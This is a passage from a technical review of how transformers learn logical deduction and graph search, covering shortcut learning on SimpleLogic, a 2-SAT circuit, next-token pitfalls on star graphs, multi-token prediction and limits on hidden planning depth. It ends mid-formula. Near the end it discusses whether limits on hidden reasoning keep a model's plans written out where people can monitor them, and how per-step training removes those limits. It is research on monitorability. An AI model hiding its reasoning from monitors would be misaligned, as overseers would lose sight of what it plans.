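An ordinary computer can solve Horn deduction in polynomial time, but the problem is complete for P, the class of all such problems, which makes it hard to speed up with parallel work. If a merging trick could cut every Horn problem to a logarithmic number of rounds at a reasonable size, then P would equal NC, the class of problems that parallel computers solve very fast, which few researchers expect. Any fixed number of layers is probably too few even for chains, and *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) makes the same argument for Horn rules. For Horn rules, even the logarithmic depth that is enough for connectivity would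 probably not be enough.

These are worst-case results, and random problems are much easier. Hari and Vishkin (2023), in *Empirical Challenge for NC Theory*, found that almost all Horn formulas from a simple random generator needed only a few parallel rounds. Training data made from random rules therefore rarely includes problems that require deep deduction, unless the experimenters select for depth.

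### BERT on SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, selected problems for depth. Each of their SimpleLogic problems has 5 to 30 statements of the form "Alice is happy", rules with one to three premises, and a depth from 0 to 6, and the model has to decide whether a query follows. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google released in 2018, and first showed that it could represent a correct solver. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of forward closure. This hand-built model solved every problem of depth up to 10.

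To train BERT, Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. Rule-Priority draws random rules and facts and then works out the answers, while Label-Priority first decides which statements are true and then draws rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
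|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds helped, but the model still fell to 55 percent at depth 6 on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority.

Zhang and colleagues blame statistical features, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so queries in problems with many rules tend to be provable. The query was provable in about half of the Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules, but in 93 percent of those with 80. When the researchers discarded examples until the number of rules (up to 80) no longer predicted the answer, the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority data dropped from 95.5 to 88.3 percent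 at depth 6. Training on the balanced data instead raised accuracy on Label-Priority from 57.3 to 68.1 percent.

Their claim that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop is a little too strong. Balancing also raises the share of unprovable queries among problems with many rules, and these may be harder for any method. Balancing also recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. The model trained on Rule-Priority may well have learned a few rounds of real deduction, because it transferred almost perfectly at depth 2. The Label-Priority model is a clearer case of a shortcut. Its accuracy on the other kind of problem rose between depths 2 and 6, whereas a model that had learned only the first few rounds should do worst on the deepest problems.

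The amount of raw data needed grows quickly as more features are removed at once. To balance problems with 15 facts, the researchers would have needed at least 5.5 times as much. Also fixing the average rule length would have raised this to 20 times, and fixing the number of rules as well, to 56 times.

### Training the shortcut away

Vompa and Tammet edit problems instead of discarding them, which is more efficient. Their procedure, r2, pairs each training problem with a near copy that has the opposite answer. To make a query unprovable, for example, it removes a rule that the proof needs and adds a useless one with the same conclusion. In Rule-Priority data, this reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

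On its own, r2 lowered the accuracy of an eight-layer model trained only to give verdicts from 88 to 56 percent on Rule-Priority problems, the kind it had trained on. Without the shortcut, the model hardly learned anything. Vompa and Tammet therefore also trained their models to write out derivations, using a mask to prevent the immediate verdict from drawing on them, and removed the causal mask within the problem. With these two changes, immediate verdicts on Label-Priority problems averaged 77 percent accuracy over three runs. Adding r2 raised this to 85 percent without increasing the amount of training data. The same models averaged 96 percent when they wrote out their steps.

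Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 closed the remaining gap at the depths used in training, up to six. Writing out the steps remained better on deeper problems, and at depths 7 to 12 the eight-layer models averaged 58 percent without written steps and 83 percent with them.

The number of premises matters most in shallow models. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of immediate verdicts on Rule-Priority problems of depth 5.

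| Layers | One premise per rule | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 |
| 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

This is expected if shallow models merge rules, which works for chains but breaks down when rules have several premises. A probe on an eight-layer model also suggests this. For deductions of depth d, the probe could decode the correct verdict at the query after about log₂ d layers when rules had one premise, but only after about d layers when they had three. A single model may therefore merge rules where possible and otherwise compute the closure round by round.

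However, Vompa and Tammet calculate that merging takes at least three layers at depth 5, so the two-layer models that reached 84 percent must have relied partly on something else. If that was a leftover shortcut, it could also make the probe's verdict appear early. Vompa and Tammet also acknowledge that neither method explains why problems of depth 6 should benefit from 128 layers.

### A 2-SAT model that tries every assignment

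In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model reached 99.76 percent accuracy, and they then worked out how it solved the problem.

The first layer parses the formula into clauses. At the second variable of each clause, its head attends to that position and the one before, so that position then holds the whole clause. The second layer uses these clauses to evaluate the formula. At the final position, only 34 of its 512 MLP neurons noticeably affect the answer. Each of them responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy and pushes the output towards "satisfiable". One strongly active neuron is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable", so the output works like a logical "or" of the neurons.

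The model tests all 32 possible assignments of the five variables in parallel instead of following chains of implications. With 20 variables, there would be over a million assignments. This is a real algorithm and needs very little depth, but its success doesn't show whether transformers learn to chain implications. Experimenters can't assume that a model uses the textbook method for a task.

Palumbo and colleagues also proposed four axioms for judging such an account. They split the model into successive parts and write a program with a matching part for each. One function translates the model's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The axioms require agreement on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

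| | Compare internal states | Put the program's result into the model and compare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Program run from the input up to this part | prefix equivalence | prefix replaceability |
| This part of the program alone | component equivalence | component replaceability |

The tests from the input onwards are needed because small errors in each part can add up. Causal scrubbing resembles the right-hand column because it evaluates an explanation by the model's output.

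The 2-SAT results show why the left-hand column matters, because a test of the answers alone would have favoured the less accurate description of the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways, as simple lists of assignments and as more complicated decision trees. The lists got at least one neuron wrong on up to 31 percent of formulas, and the trees on up to 18 percent. Replacing the neurons' activity with the lists' predictions changed at most 0.3 percent of the answers, against 1.3 percent for the trees. These changes were this small only because the researchers set active neurons to an artificially high value. Without this, the replacement changed up to 14 percent of answers for the lists and 25 percent for the trees.

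Applying the axioms still requires judgement. When Palumbo and colleagues applied them to a known account of a model that adds numbers modulo 113, one part of the account either matched perfectly or failed on every input, depending on how they rounded its values.

### Backtracking in written steps

For general SAT, even many rounds of deduction may not be enough, so a solver may have to guess and undo wrong guesses. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) constructed a transformer with seven layers and five heads per layer that does this by writing out its guesses, deductions and decisions to backtrack as tokens.

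Each deduction takes several premises, and the construction handles them by counting. The clause "not x or not y or z" means the same as x ∧ y → z. The model represents a clause as a vector with one entry for every variable and one for every negation, and it represents the current assignment as a vector of the same form that marks everything not yet false. The inner product of the two vectors is the number of alternatives in the clause that are still open. If it is 0, the assignment contradicts the clause. If it is 1 and the last alternative has no value yet, that alternative must be true. In the example, once x and y are true, only z remains, so z must be true. Attention can check all clauses this way in one forward pass, so a round of deduction needs only a fixed number of layers. The model spreads the rounds over the tokens it writes.

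In the worst case, the construction writes p · 2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. It correctly answered all the random formulas that Pan and colleagues tried, and never needed more than 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables.

They then trained ordinary transformers, with 70 and 160 million parameters, on written solutions to formulas with 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. To rule out shortcuts, one set consisted of pairs of formulas that differ in a single token and have opposite answers. On new formulas with the same numbers of variables as in training, the models gave the right answer at least 99 percent of the time, even when the formulas came from a different generator. Between 86 and 99 percent of their solutions were valid at every step. BERT, which had to answer without writing out steps, had failed at this kind of transfer on a different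 task.

Accuracy fell sharply on problems with more variables than those in training. Pan and colleagues say this agrees with their theory, in which model size depends on the number of variables. But their construction handles 4 to 20 variables with one set of weights, so the theory doesn't explain why a model trained on 10 variables should fail on 15. Some failures may also be solutions that ran out of space, since the researchers counted unfinished solutions as wrong.

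### The missing case

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full account of how a small trained transformer does deep deduction with several premises in one forward pass. Vompa and Tammet have models that come close to doing this, but they studied the models with probes and did not intervene on the computation.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, explain a single deduction of this kind. Their eight-layer model solves Sudoku puzzles by writing one move at a time. Its middle layers record which digits each row, column and box already contains, and neurons in the last layer detect when eight of the nine digits are impossible in a particular cell. When the researchers altered the record to show the right digit as already taken, the model changed its move 99 percent of the time. But each deduction starts from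 the digits already on the board, so the model links deductions through the moves it writes.

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a 280-parameter model that handles depth without writing out intermediate steps. It evaluates nested expressions of "and", "or" and "not" by running the same layer repeatedly, starting with the innermost brackets. After training on expressions of depth 1 and 2, it evaluated deeper ones without error. However, the researchers built in a mechanism that counts brackets and marks what to evaluate next, whereas a model given shuffled Horn rules has to identify for itself which rules are ready to apply.

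The six-rule example suggests an experiment that could fill the gap. If a model computes the closure round by round, it must at some point mark D as proved, and erasing that mark should stop it from proving F. If it merges rules instead, it could derive A ∧ B → F directly, and erasing any such mark would make no difference.

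## Why next-token training can miss the algorithm

Both limited depth and the training method can keep a transformer from learning to search. On star graphs, weights that solve the task exist, but ordinary next-token training doesn't find them, and the models end up guessing.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent network Mamba on star graphs. Each training set contained 200,000 graphs of one shape, with random labels and shuffled edges. On new graphs of the same shape, all three models found the right path about as often as a random choice of branch would. That was about 49 percent of the time with two branches and 19 or 20 percent with five.

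On star graphs, the error comes at the first node. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied that node, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even on branches of 40 nodes. This differs from the familiar problem of small errors adding up. A model that gets 1 percent of tokens wrong will complete a 200-token answer without an error only 13 percent of the time, even though it has learned to predict the next token well.

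### The loss, token by token

In ordinary training, the input at each step contains the correct earlier part of the answer, whatever the model would have written itself. This is teacher forcing. In the two-branch example with m = 3, the start is 4, the goal is 11 and the answer is 9, 2, 11. If G stands for the prompt, the loss is

$$-\log p(9 \mid G)\;-\;\log p(2 \mid G, 9)\;-\;\log p(11 \mid G, 9, 2).$$

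| Target | Answer shown so far | What the model needs | Loss without any search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | nothing | a search back from the goal | 0.69 |
| 2 | 9 | the edge 9→2 | 0 |
| 11 | 9, 2 | the edge 2→11 | 0 |

A model that guesses evenly among the seven nodes has a total loss of 5.84. A model that looks up one edge at a time, and guesses between the two children of node 4, has a loss of 0.69, which is nearly nine tenths lower, even though it never uses the goal.

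Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They tested for it by giving the models a random child of the start node as the first step of the path. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models followed that branch to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

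Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the remaining 0.69 rarely pushes the model towards a search, because a search helps only when every step is correct. Suppose three layers must each learn one lookup, and each layer could learn any of ten operations. Only one of the thousand combinations gives the right node, and a combination with one wrong lookup does no better than one with three. This fits their finding that GPT-2 Large stayed at chance even when the first node was its only target.

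The argument rests on strong assumptions, and the paper lists several exceptions. If training favours the same operation in every layer, there are only ten possibilities to try. A parallel method such as merging may not need a long chain. Gradient descent also adjusts all layers gradually instead of testing combinations. In the two-hop task with distractors, training stayed on a plateau for a long time but eventually left it.

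### Hiding the answer or reversing it

Teacherless training removes the shortcut by replacing the answer in the input with copies of a dummy token, while the targets stay the same. The model then has to predict 2 without seeing 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried ordinary training on reversed answers, which run from the goal to the start. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large.

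| Branches | Nodes per branch, with the start | Ordinary | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. The failures usually happened because the model couldn't fit even the training graphs. The small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph shape, and Mamba didn't succeed on any.

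Where it works, the targets get progressively harder. In the example, node 2 is one lookup back from the goal and node 9 is two, so learning to find node 2 prepares the model to find node 9. Accuracy in GPT-2 Large did rise first for the nodes nearest the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan take the reversed results as confirmation that their models can express the right-to-left solution. The teacherless results are better evidence, because a model that writes the path in reverse needs only one lookup per forward pass, whereas the teacherless model has to find the first node without any of the answer in its input.

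### Too much supervision

Frydenlund confirms the failure but disagrees about its cause. In 40 runs with two to five branches of four or six edges, ordinary training never got clearly above chance, although every training graph was new. Frydenlund blames excess supervision, arguing that the answer tokens in the input also act as supervision and turn all but one of the targets into practice at single lookups. The model therefore lacks practice on smaller versions of the search.

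Several changes to training provide this practice. The table shows the percentage of runs, usually out of five, that exceeded 95 percent accuracy on graphs with two branches. A dash means Frydenlund reports no such run.

| Change | 4 edges per branch | 6 edges | 8 edges | 11 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Hide random answer tokens | 60 | 60 | 40 | – |
| Train mostly on branching trees | 100 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
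| Place the training goal anywhere on its branch | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| At each step, rank all remaining path nodes in order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| List the edges of each branch in order | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Moving the goal illustrates this most clearly. If the goal is a1, the model can copy it. If the goal is a2, the model needs one lookup to find a1, and if the goal is a3, it needs two. The Clever Hans cheat remains available for every later node, so a model can learn the search without being kept from using the cheat.

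The same reasoning may explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model learned backward chaining from ordinary next-token training. Paths in their trees can branch again close to the goal, where the model needs only one or two lookups to choose the right branch.

The last row of the table counts against Frydenlund's further conclusion that practice on smaller problems is necessary. Training succeeded there on branches of up to six edges, even though the graphs were all the same size and the full answer was visible. Frydenlund attributes that success to the causal mask. When the edges are in order, the model needs to learn only one way of passing information along, but in a shuffled list it needs two, because the next edge of a branch may come before or after the current one.

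Another experiment suggests that following a branch is harder than choosing one. Before answering, the models had to write the first and last node of each branch as a pair, with the pairs sorted by label. With four branches, they learned to write the sorted nodes but only guessed the other node in each pair, even though each first node leads to just one last node. Across all versions of this experiment, only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

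Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training causes similar failures in other work that requires planning, such as plotting a story, but they did not test this on stories. Frydenlund doubts it, because such small changes make star graphs learnable. The results show that next-token training can solve the task, but that success depends heavily on the set-up. Moving the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs in Frydenlund's set-up, but in only 3 of 20 with the original fixed training set and prompt format. The change that worked best on long branches, ranking the remaining nodes, adds a loss on later tokens, so it is not pure next-token prediction.

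### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a more common way of adding later tokens to the loss. In the version that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied, one shared transformer has k output heads, and head m predicts the token m places ahead. For a sequence of T tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

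With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. After training, only the first head generates the answer, one token at a time, so any improvement must come from how training the extra heads changed the shared network.

On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent with half a million training examples. More data did not help the next-token model.

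Huang and colleagues then used five-node binary trees, where later steps also branch, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Next-token training now made progress as the data or the model grew. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so its benefit can't come only from blocking the Clever Hans cheat. The settings with little data or a small model are also the most informative, because trees this small allow a limited number of different problems, which a large model with plenty of data could memorise.

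The gain was largest on 3-SAT, where models had to write an assignment of seven variables that satisfied 45 clauses, each with three alternatives. Accuracy was 10.4 percent with next-token training, 28.2 percent when the model predicted two tokens at a time, 69.5 percent with three and 87.5 percent with seven. Seven tokens cover roughly the whole answer if each variable takes one. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent.

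### How the extra head leads to a backward search

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues analysed a two-layer disentangled transformer on the smallest star graph, with two paths of three nodes. The prompt ends with the goal, a2, followed by the start, R, and the hard target is a1. This circuit solves it:

| Layer | At the last position, which holds R | At a2 in the edge a1→a2 |
|---|---|---|
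| 1 | copies a2 from the position before | copies a1 from the position before |
| 2 | finds a2 in the edge list and copies a1 from there | |

Layer 1 uses only one rule, "attend to the previous position". Layer 2 also has to avoid attending to the other copy of a2, which is in the query.

Next-token training from zero weights pushes layer 1 away from this rule. At first, layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so making layer 1 copy a1 more often lowers the loss. The node a1 occurs twice in the edge list but never just before R, where the goal is. Training therefore weakens attention to the previous position and strengthens attention to positions further back.

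The extra head reads the output of layer 1 directly. At R, it has to predict the token two places ahead, which is the goal. The goal is always in the position just before R, but it is in any given place in the edge list at most a quarter of the time, so the extra loss strengthens attention to the previous position regardless of what layer 2 is doing. Once layer 1 reliably attends to the previous position, the next-token loss can train layer 2 to find the goal in the edge list.

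The result is one step of backward chaining, with layer 2 acting as a deduction head. The training answers still run from start to goal, and the data doesn't require a backward search. The backward direction comes from the objective, which adds the goal itself as an extra target. The hard node is then one lookup away from the goal.

The proof covers much less than the experiments. It concerns a single backward lookup and assumes that attention in layer 1 depends only on distance and that the two layers are trained one after the other. On five-node paths, the token two places after R is a2, not the goal, so the argument doesn't directly explain the 100 percent accuracy there. The second head must still predict the goal at a2, which might provide a similar signal.

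The circuit also gets the easy token wrong. When a1 replaces R in the prompt, the goal is still one position back, so the same lookup returns a1 again instead of a2. The gradient that could correct this is nearly zero.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths of five nodes. With next-token training, the model reached 97 percent accuracy on the training graphs but only 20 percent on new ones. With three-token prediction, it reached 100 percent on both. When writing the hard node, the three-token model attended strongly to the goal in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token model attended mainly to the start in layers 7 and 8. These attention patterns are averages over heads and test graphs, and they were not tested with interventions. They suggest that the three-token model reads the goal early, but they don't show how it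 gets from the goal to the hard node.

### Other training objectives

Training a model to predict its hidden vectors as well as tokens can also make it prepare for later steps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and next-token prediction are both perfect, each vector contains everything from the earlier tokens that matters for predicting the rest. The small network can't attend to the edge list, so on a star graph the vector at the start would have to contain information about the path. Teoh and colleagues report better lookahead planning than with next-token training alone.

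Any-order prediction trains a model to work from later tokens to earlier ones, as well as from earlier to later. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) hide a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and train the model to fill them in. They tested this mainly on facts stored in the weights. After training on pairs of keys and values, left-to-right models never produced the right key for a given value, while models trained in any order always did. On fictional biographies, any-order training raised accuracy at naming a person from a birth date from 0 to 68 percent. Models trained this way also showed signs of better planning on a small graph task.

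## Training data, curricula and the number of hidden steps a model discovers

Multi-token prediction and the other remedies discussed so far change what a model has to predict, but the choice of training graphs can matter just as much. A model may be able to execute more hidden steps than it discovers by itself when training rewards only the final answer. For example, a network may have the capacity for a six-step search but never learn it during training.

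Xu and colleagues set out to measure the number of steps that models discover. Their paper, *The Depth Ceiling*, appeared in April 2026.

### One question at one depth

The task uses star graphs with k branches of m edges each. The prompt gives the shuffled edges, the start and the goal, and the model outputs only the first node on the branch that leads to the goal. Since there are no later answer tokens, the Clever Hans cheat of teacher forcing can't arise. The lookahead is always m, the length of every branch. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single combination of k and m, so it never saw an easier version of the problem.

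The eight-layer, one-head transformer had 1.6 million parameters and started from random weights. The other models were pretrained language models that were then fine-tuned. The researchers tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches.

| Model | Training graphs | Longest branches learned | Numbers of branches learned at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 edges | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 edges | all |
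| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 edges | all except 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 edges | all |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 edges | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 edges | all except 4 |

Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but discovered only two more steps. However, the larger models trained on far fewer graphs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. GPT-4o learned five-edge branches when there were three or five of them, but not when there were four. A fixed limit on depth would not produce this pattern, so luck in training probably plays a part. GPT-4o is also very unlikely to have discovered a search procedure from 100 examples. It was already above chance on four-edge branches before any fine-tuning, so the examples more likely improved an ability it had from pretraining.

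To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into what they call skill:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Guessing among the start node's neighbours gives a skill of 0, and perfect accuracy gives a skill of 1. With two branches, 70 percent accuracy gives a skill of 0.4, and with ten it gives 0.67. A model has "latent planning capability" at depth m if, for at least one number of branches, guessing would reach the model's score no more than once in 100,000 tests.

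By this measure OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt but not fine-tune, managed five steps from instructions alone and seven when the prompt included three solved examples. The lower figure is partly due to the test's size. On six-edge branches, GPT-5.4 scored above chance for every number of branches, but with ten branches it got 25 out of 100 answers right (a skill of 0.17), one short of the 26 needed to count as a success.

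### A jump or nothing

The fine-tuned language models, like the small transformer, first learned to name any neighbour of the start and only then, if at all, to find the right branch. The first phase took longer with more branches, and the small transformer never completed it when there were ten. The language models always completed it, so all their failures came in the second phase, where accuracy either jumped to nearly 100 percent or stayed at chance.

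Models with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four edges, as did models with more heads or wider vectors. Eight layers should have been enough, since at one edge per layer they can climb seven edges. Some of the modified models did worse than the original, such as one with eight heads that couldn't solve three-edge graphs with five branches, which the original could.

More data might raise the ceiling, since the small transformer trained on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times and had ample opportunity to memorise them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt it, because performance drops so abruptly from one depth to the next.

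To study the successful models, they computed a backtracking ratio, which is the share of the last position's attention to edges, summed over the layers, that goes to edges on the correct path. With k branches, attention spread evenly over the edges would give 1/k. With two branches, where the model may work by elimination, the ratio was 0.50. The ratio alone can't identify a backward search, since summing over layers discards the order. It could also miss a search at other positions, such as path merging.

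### Executing more steps than training finds

Xu and colleagues then tested each language model, trained on the hardest graphs it had learned, at other depths. All except Qwen2.5-7B scored above chance on graphs one step deeper than those they had trained on. Qwen3-8B, for example, could not learn five-edge branches by training on them, but it solved some of them after training on four-edge branches. Qwen3-32B, trained on five steps, stayed above chance up to eight.

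On deeper graphs, many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far along it. Suppose the goal is a4 and the correct answer is a1. A model that answers a2 has found the right branch but stopped one node short. Such errors made up 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes. Models that were still guessing never showed this pattern. Xu and colleagues conclude that a learned strategy can run for only a limited number of steps.

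Qwen2.5-7B's result has another possible explanation. The model had trained only on three-edge branches, where the first node after the start is always two edges above the goal. A model that learned to go back exactly two edges would answer a2 whenever the goal is a4, regardless of how many steps it was able to take. The other models solved branches shorter than those they had trained on, so they can't have been relying on such a simple rule. Qwen2.5-7B wasn't tested this way because the experiment included no branches shorter than three edges.

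The clearest evidence that a model can carry out more hidden steps than it discovers from answers alone comes from the small transformer. The researchers first trained it to write out the path back from the goal, then removed the written nodes one by one, starting with the goal, until only the answer was left. After this training, the same architecture could name the first node on two-branch graphs with six edges per branch, twice the depth it had reached when trained on answers alone. With more than two branches, it still failed beyond three edges.

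A newer experiment went much further. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on star graphs with five branches. They added one dot to the prompt for each step of the backward search. During training, a linear layer had to read the node found at step i from the model's last hidden vector at the i-th dot, h_i. The loss was

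$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \text{CE}(W h_i, v_i),$$

where s is the number of steps, v_i is the correct node at step i, W contains the weights of the linear layer, and CE is the usual prediction error. The researchers removed the linear layer after training, so it gave the model no help with the test questions.

When the training signal covered only the answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 2 steps and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 3. With a signal for each step, they solved 18 and 15. Both versions had the dots, so the extra positions can't explain the difference. Ashuach and colleagues count the edges from the goal to the answer, not to the start, so their figures are one lower than those of Xu and colleagues on the same graph. The 18 steps may not be a limit, because a deeper graph with five branches would have needed more than the 100 available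 node labels. On graphs with three branches, models reached 31 steps with longer training.

These results show that the low figures for answer-only training come from the training, not from a lack of layers. They don't show what a model would discover on its own, because the extra signal tells it which nodes to find and in what order.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues hope that models unable to discover long hidden searches will have to write out complex plans, which people or other models can then monitor. This safety benefit would depend on how developers train their models, because a training signal for each step removes much of the limit on hidden search.

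### Why easy examples help

Models trained on a mixture of depths get far beyond five steps without any supervision on the intermediate steps. The six-layer models of Saparov and colleagues handled a lookahead of 20 after training on balanced graphs, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 256 with a curriculum. Exposure to intermediate depths does guide a model to the strategy, as Xu and colleagues object, but such guidance is easy to provide and probably common. Ordinary text contains easy problems as well as hard ones, so training on a single depth may be the less natural test.

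However, comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of mixing depths, because Saparov and colleagues also trained on 883 million graphs instead of 100,000 and removed the causal mask. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison and an accompanying theory.

Their task replaces graphs with permutations, which are one-to-one maps from N items to the same N items. The prompt lists k permutations, σ₁ to σ_k, and a starting item x. Another k permutations, π₁ to π_k, stay the same throughout training but never appear in the prompt, so the model has to learn them. The answer is

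$$(\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \dots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x),$$

which means applying π₁ first, then σ₁, and so on. Each pair of permutations is one hop. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this. Its first layer computes one hop, and each later layer doubles the range, so four layers cover eight hops.

Those weights are hard to find from k-hop examples alone. Wang, Nichani and colleagues consider learners that can only use averages over their data, measured with limited precision, which is a common stand-in for gradient descent. They prove that the work or the amount of data must then grow exponentially with k, even though roughly kN log N examples contain enough information in principle. A partly correct solution does no better than a wrong one, so the learner can't detect from the averages that it is close. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar argument about star graphs.

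Adding examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k hops makes the cost polynomial. The researchers prove this for a curriculum that presents the lengths in order, and also for a mixture that presents them all at once. The mixture works because the layers can only learn one after another:

1. At first, layer 1 attends equally to every position and therefore writes the same average everywhere. Layer 2 has nothing to match, and its gradient is zero.
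2. The one-hop examples train layer 1, because they need no other layer.
3. Once layer 1 works, its output differs between positions. The two-hop examples now produce a gradient for layer 2, which then makes layer 3 trainable.

The easy examples thus create a curriculum without explicit scheduling. As the theory predicts, a standard transformer learned the four-hop task from 100,000 examples drawn evenly from one, two and four hops, but not from four-hop examples alone.

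Wang, Nichani and colleagues simplified their theory heavily by fixing in advance what each layer copies and giving each number of hops its own output weights. Their impossibility result also depends on the permutations being hidden, but a star-graph prompt contains all the information needed to find the path. The result therefore doesn't prove that training on deep star graphs alone must fail.

Easy examples also seem to matter for written reasoning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies models that write out their steps but are rewarded only for the final answer. Training finds an efficient procedure that also works on longer problems if the data contains enough simple examples, but learning becomes intractable otherwise. The paper suggests adding simple problems even if the model will face only hard ones in use.

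Training on short problems may still take many updates. In the tree-search theory of *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, the training trees are at most two levels deep, but the bound on the number of updates still grows as k^L, where k is the number of children per node and L is the depth the model must eventually handle.

A curriculum also can't make up for missing computation. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to decide whether one node in a graph can be reached from another, using extra internal passes whose results it doesn't write out as words. The model needed both the curriculum and the extra passes. Its accuracy was 47.8 percent without the curriculum, and 49.0 percent with the curriculum but no extra passes.

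### How hard graphs strengthen a shortcut

On star graphs with equal branches, no shortcut does better than guessing. The connectivity problem does have a shortcut that beats guessing, and training on examples that are too hard can make the model worse at that problem.

Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random 20-node graphs, showing each graph only once. Each possible edge had an 8 percent chance of being present. The researchers counted a graph as correct only if the model was right about every pair of nodes. Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs, but close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node is joined to every other). Neither adding layers nor searching extensively for better training settings fixed this.

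Both kinds of test graph are within reach of two layers, which can cover nine edges in the disentangled transformer. To find out what had gone wrong, Ye and colleagues examined that simplified model. The labels of the nodes are arbitrary, so a sensible model should treat all nodes alike. If each layer does so, and no weight is negative, its weights must have the form

$$W_\ell = P_\ell \otimes I + Q_\ell \otimes J.$$

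I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and ⊗ means that each entry of P or Q multiplies a copy of I or J. The I part matches each node only with itself, and the J part matches every node with every node. Models trained from random weights without this constraint ended up close to this form.

Given the adjacency matrix A, the I part computes A · A, which counts the neighbours that two nodes share. Repeating this over the layers gives the matrix powers that solve the problem. The J part computes A · J · A, whose entry for two nodes is the product of their degrees, which doesn't depend on whether a path connects them. The J part still helps on random graphs, because two nodes with many neighbours are usually in the same large connected component. The table, which counts each node as its own neighbour, shows why it fails on the test graphs.

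| Two nodes | Shared neighbours | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|
| In the same clique | 10 | 100 |
| In different cliques | 0 | 100 |
| Next to each other inside a chain | 2 | 9 |
| Inside different chains | 0 | 9 |

Whether training strengthens the degree channel depends on the graphs. Let φ be the probability that the model assigns to a connection between two nodes, and suppose, to keep things simple, that a slightly stronger degree channel raises the scores of all pairs equally. The loss then changes in proportion to

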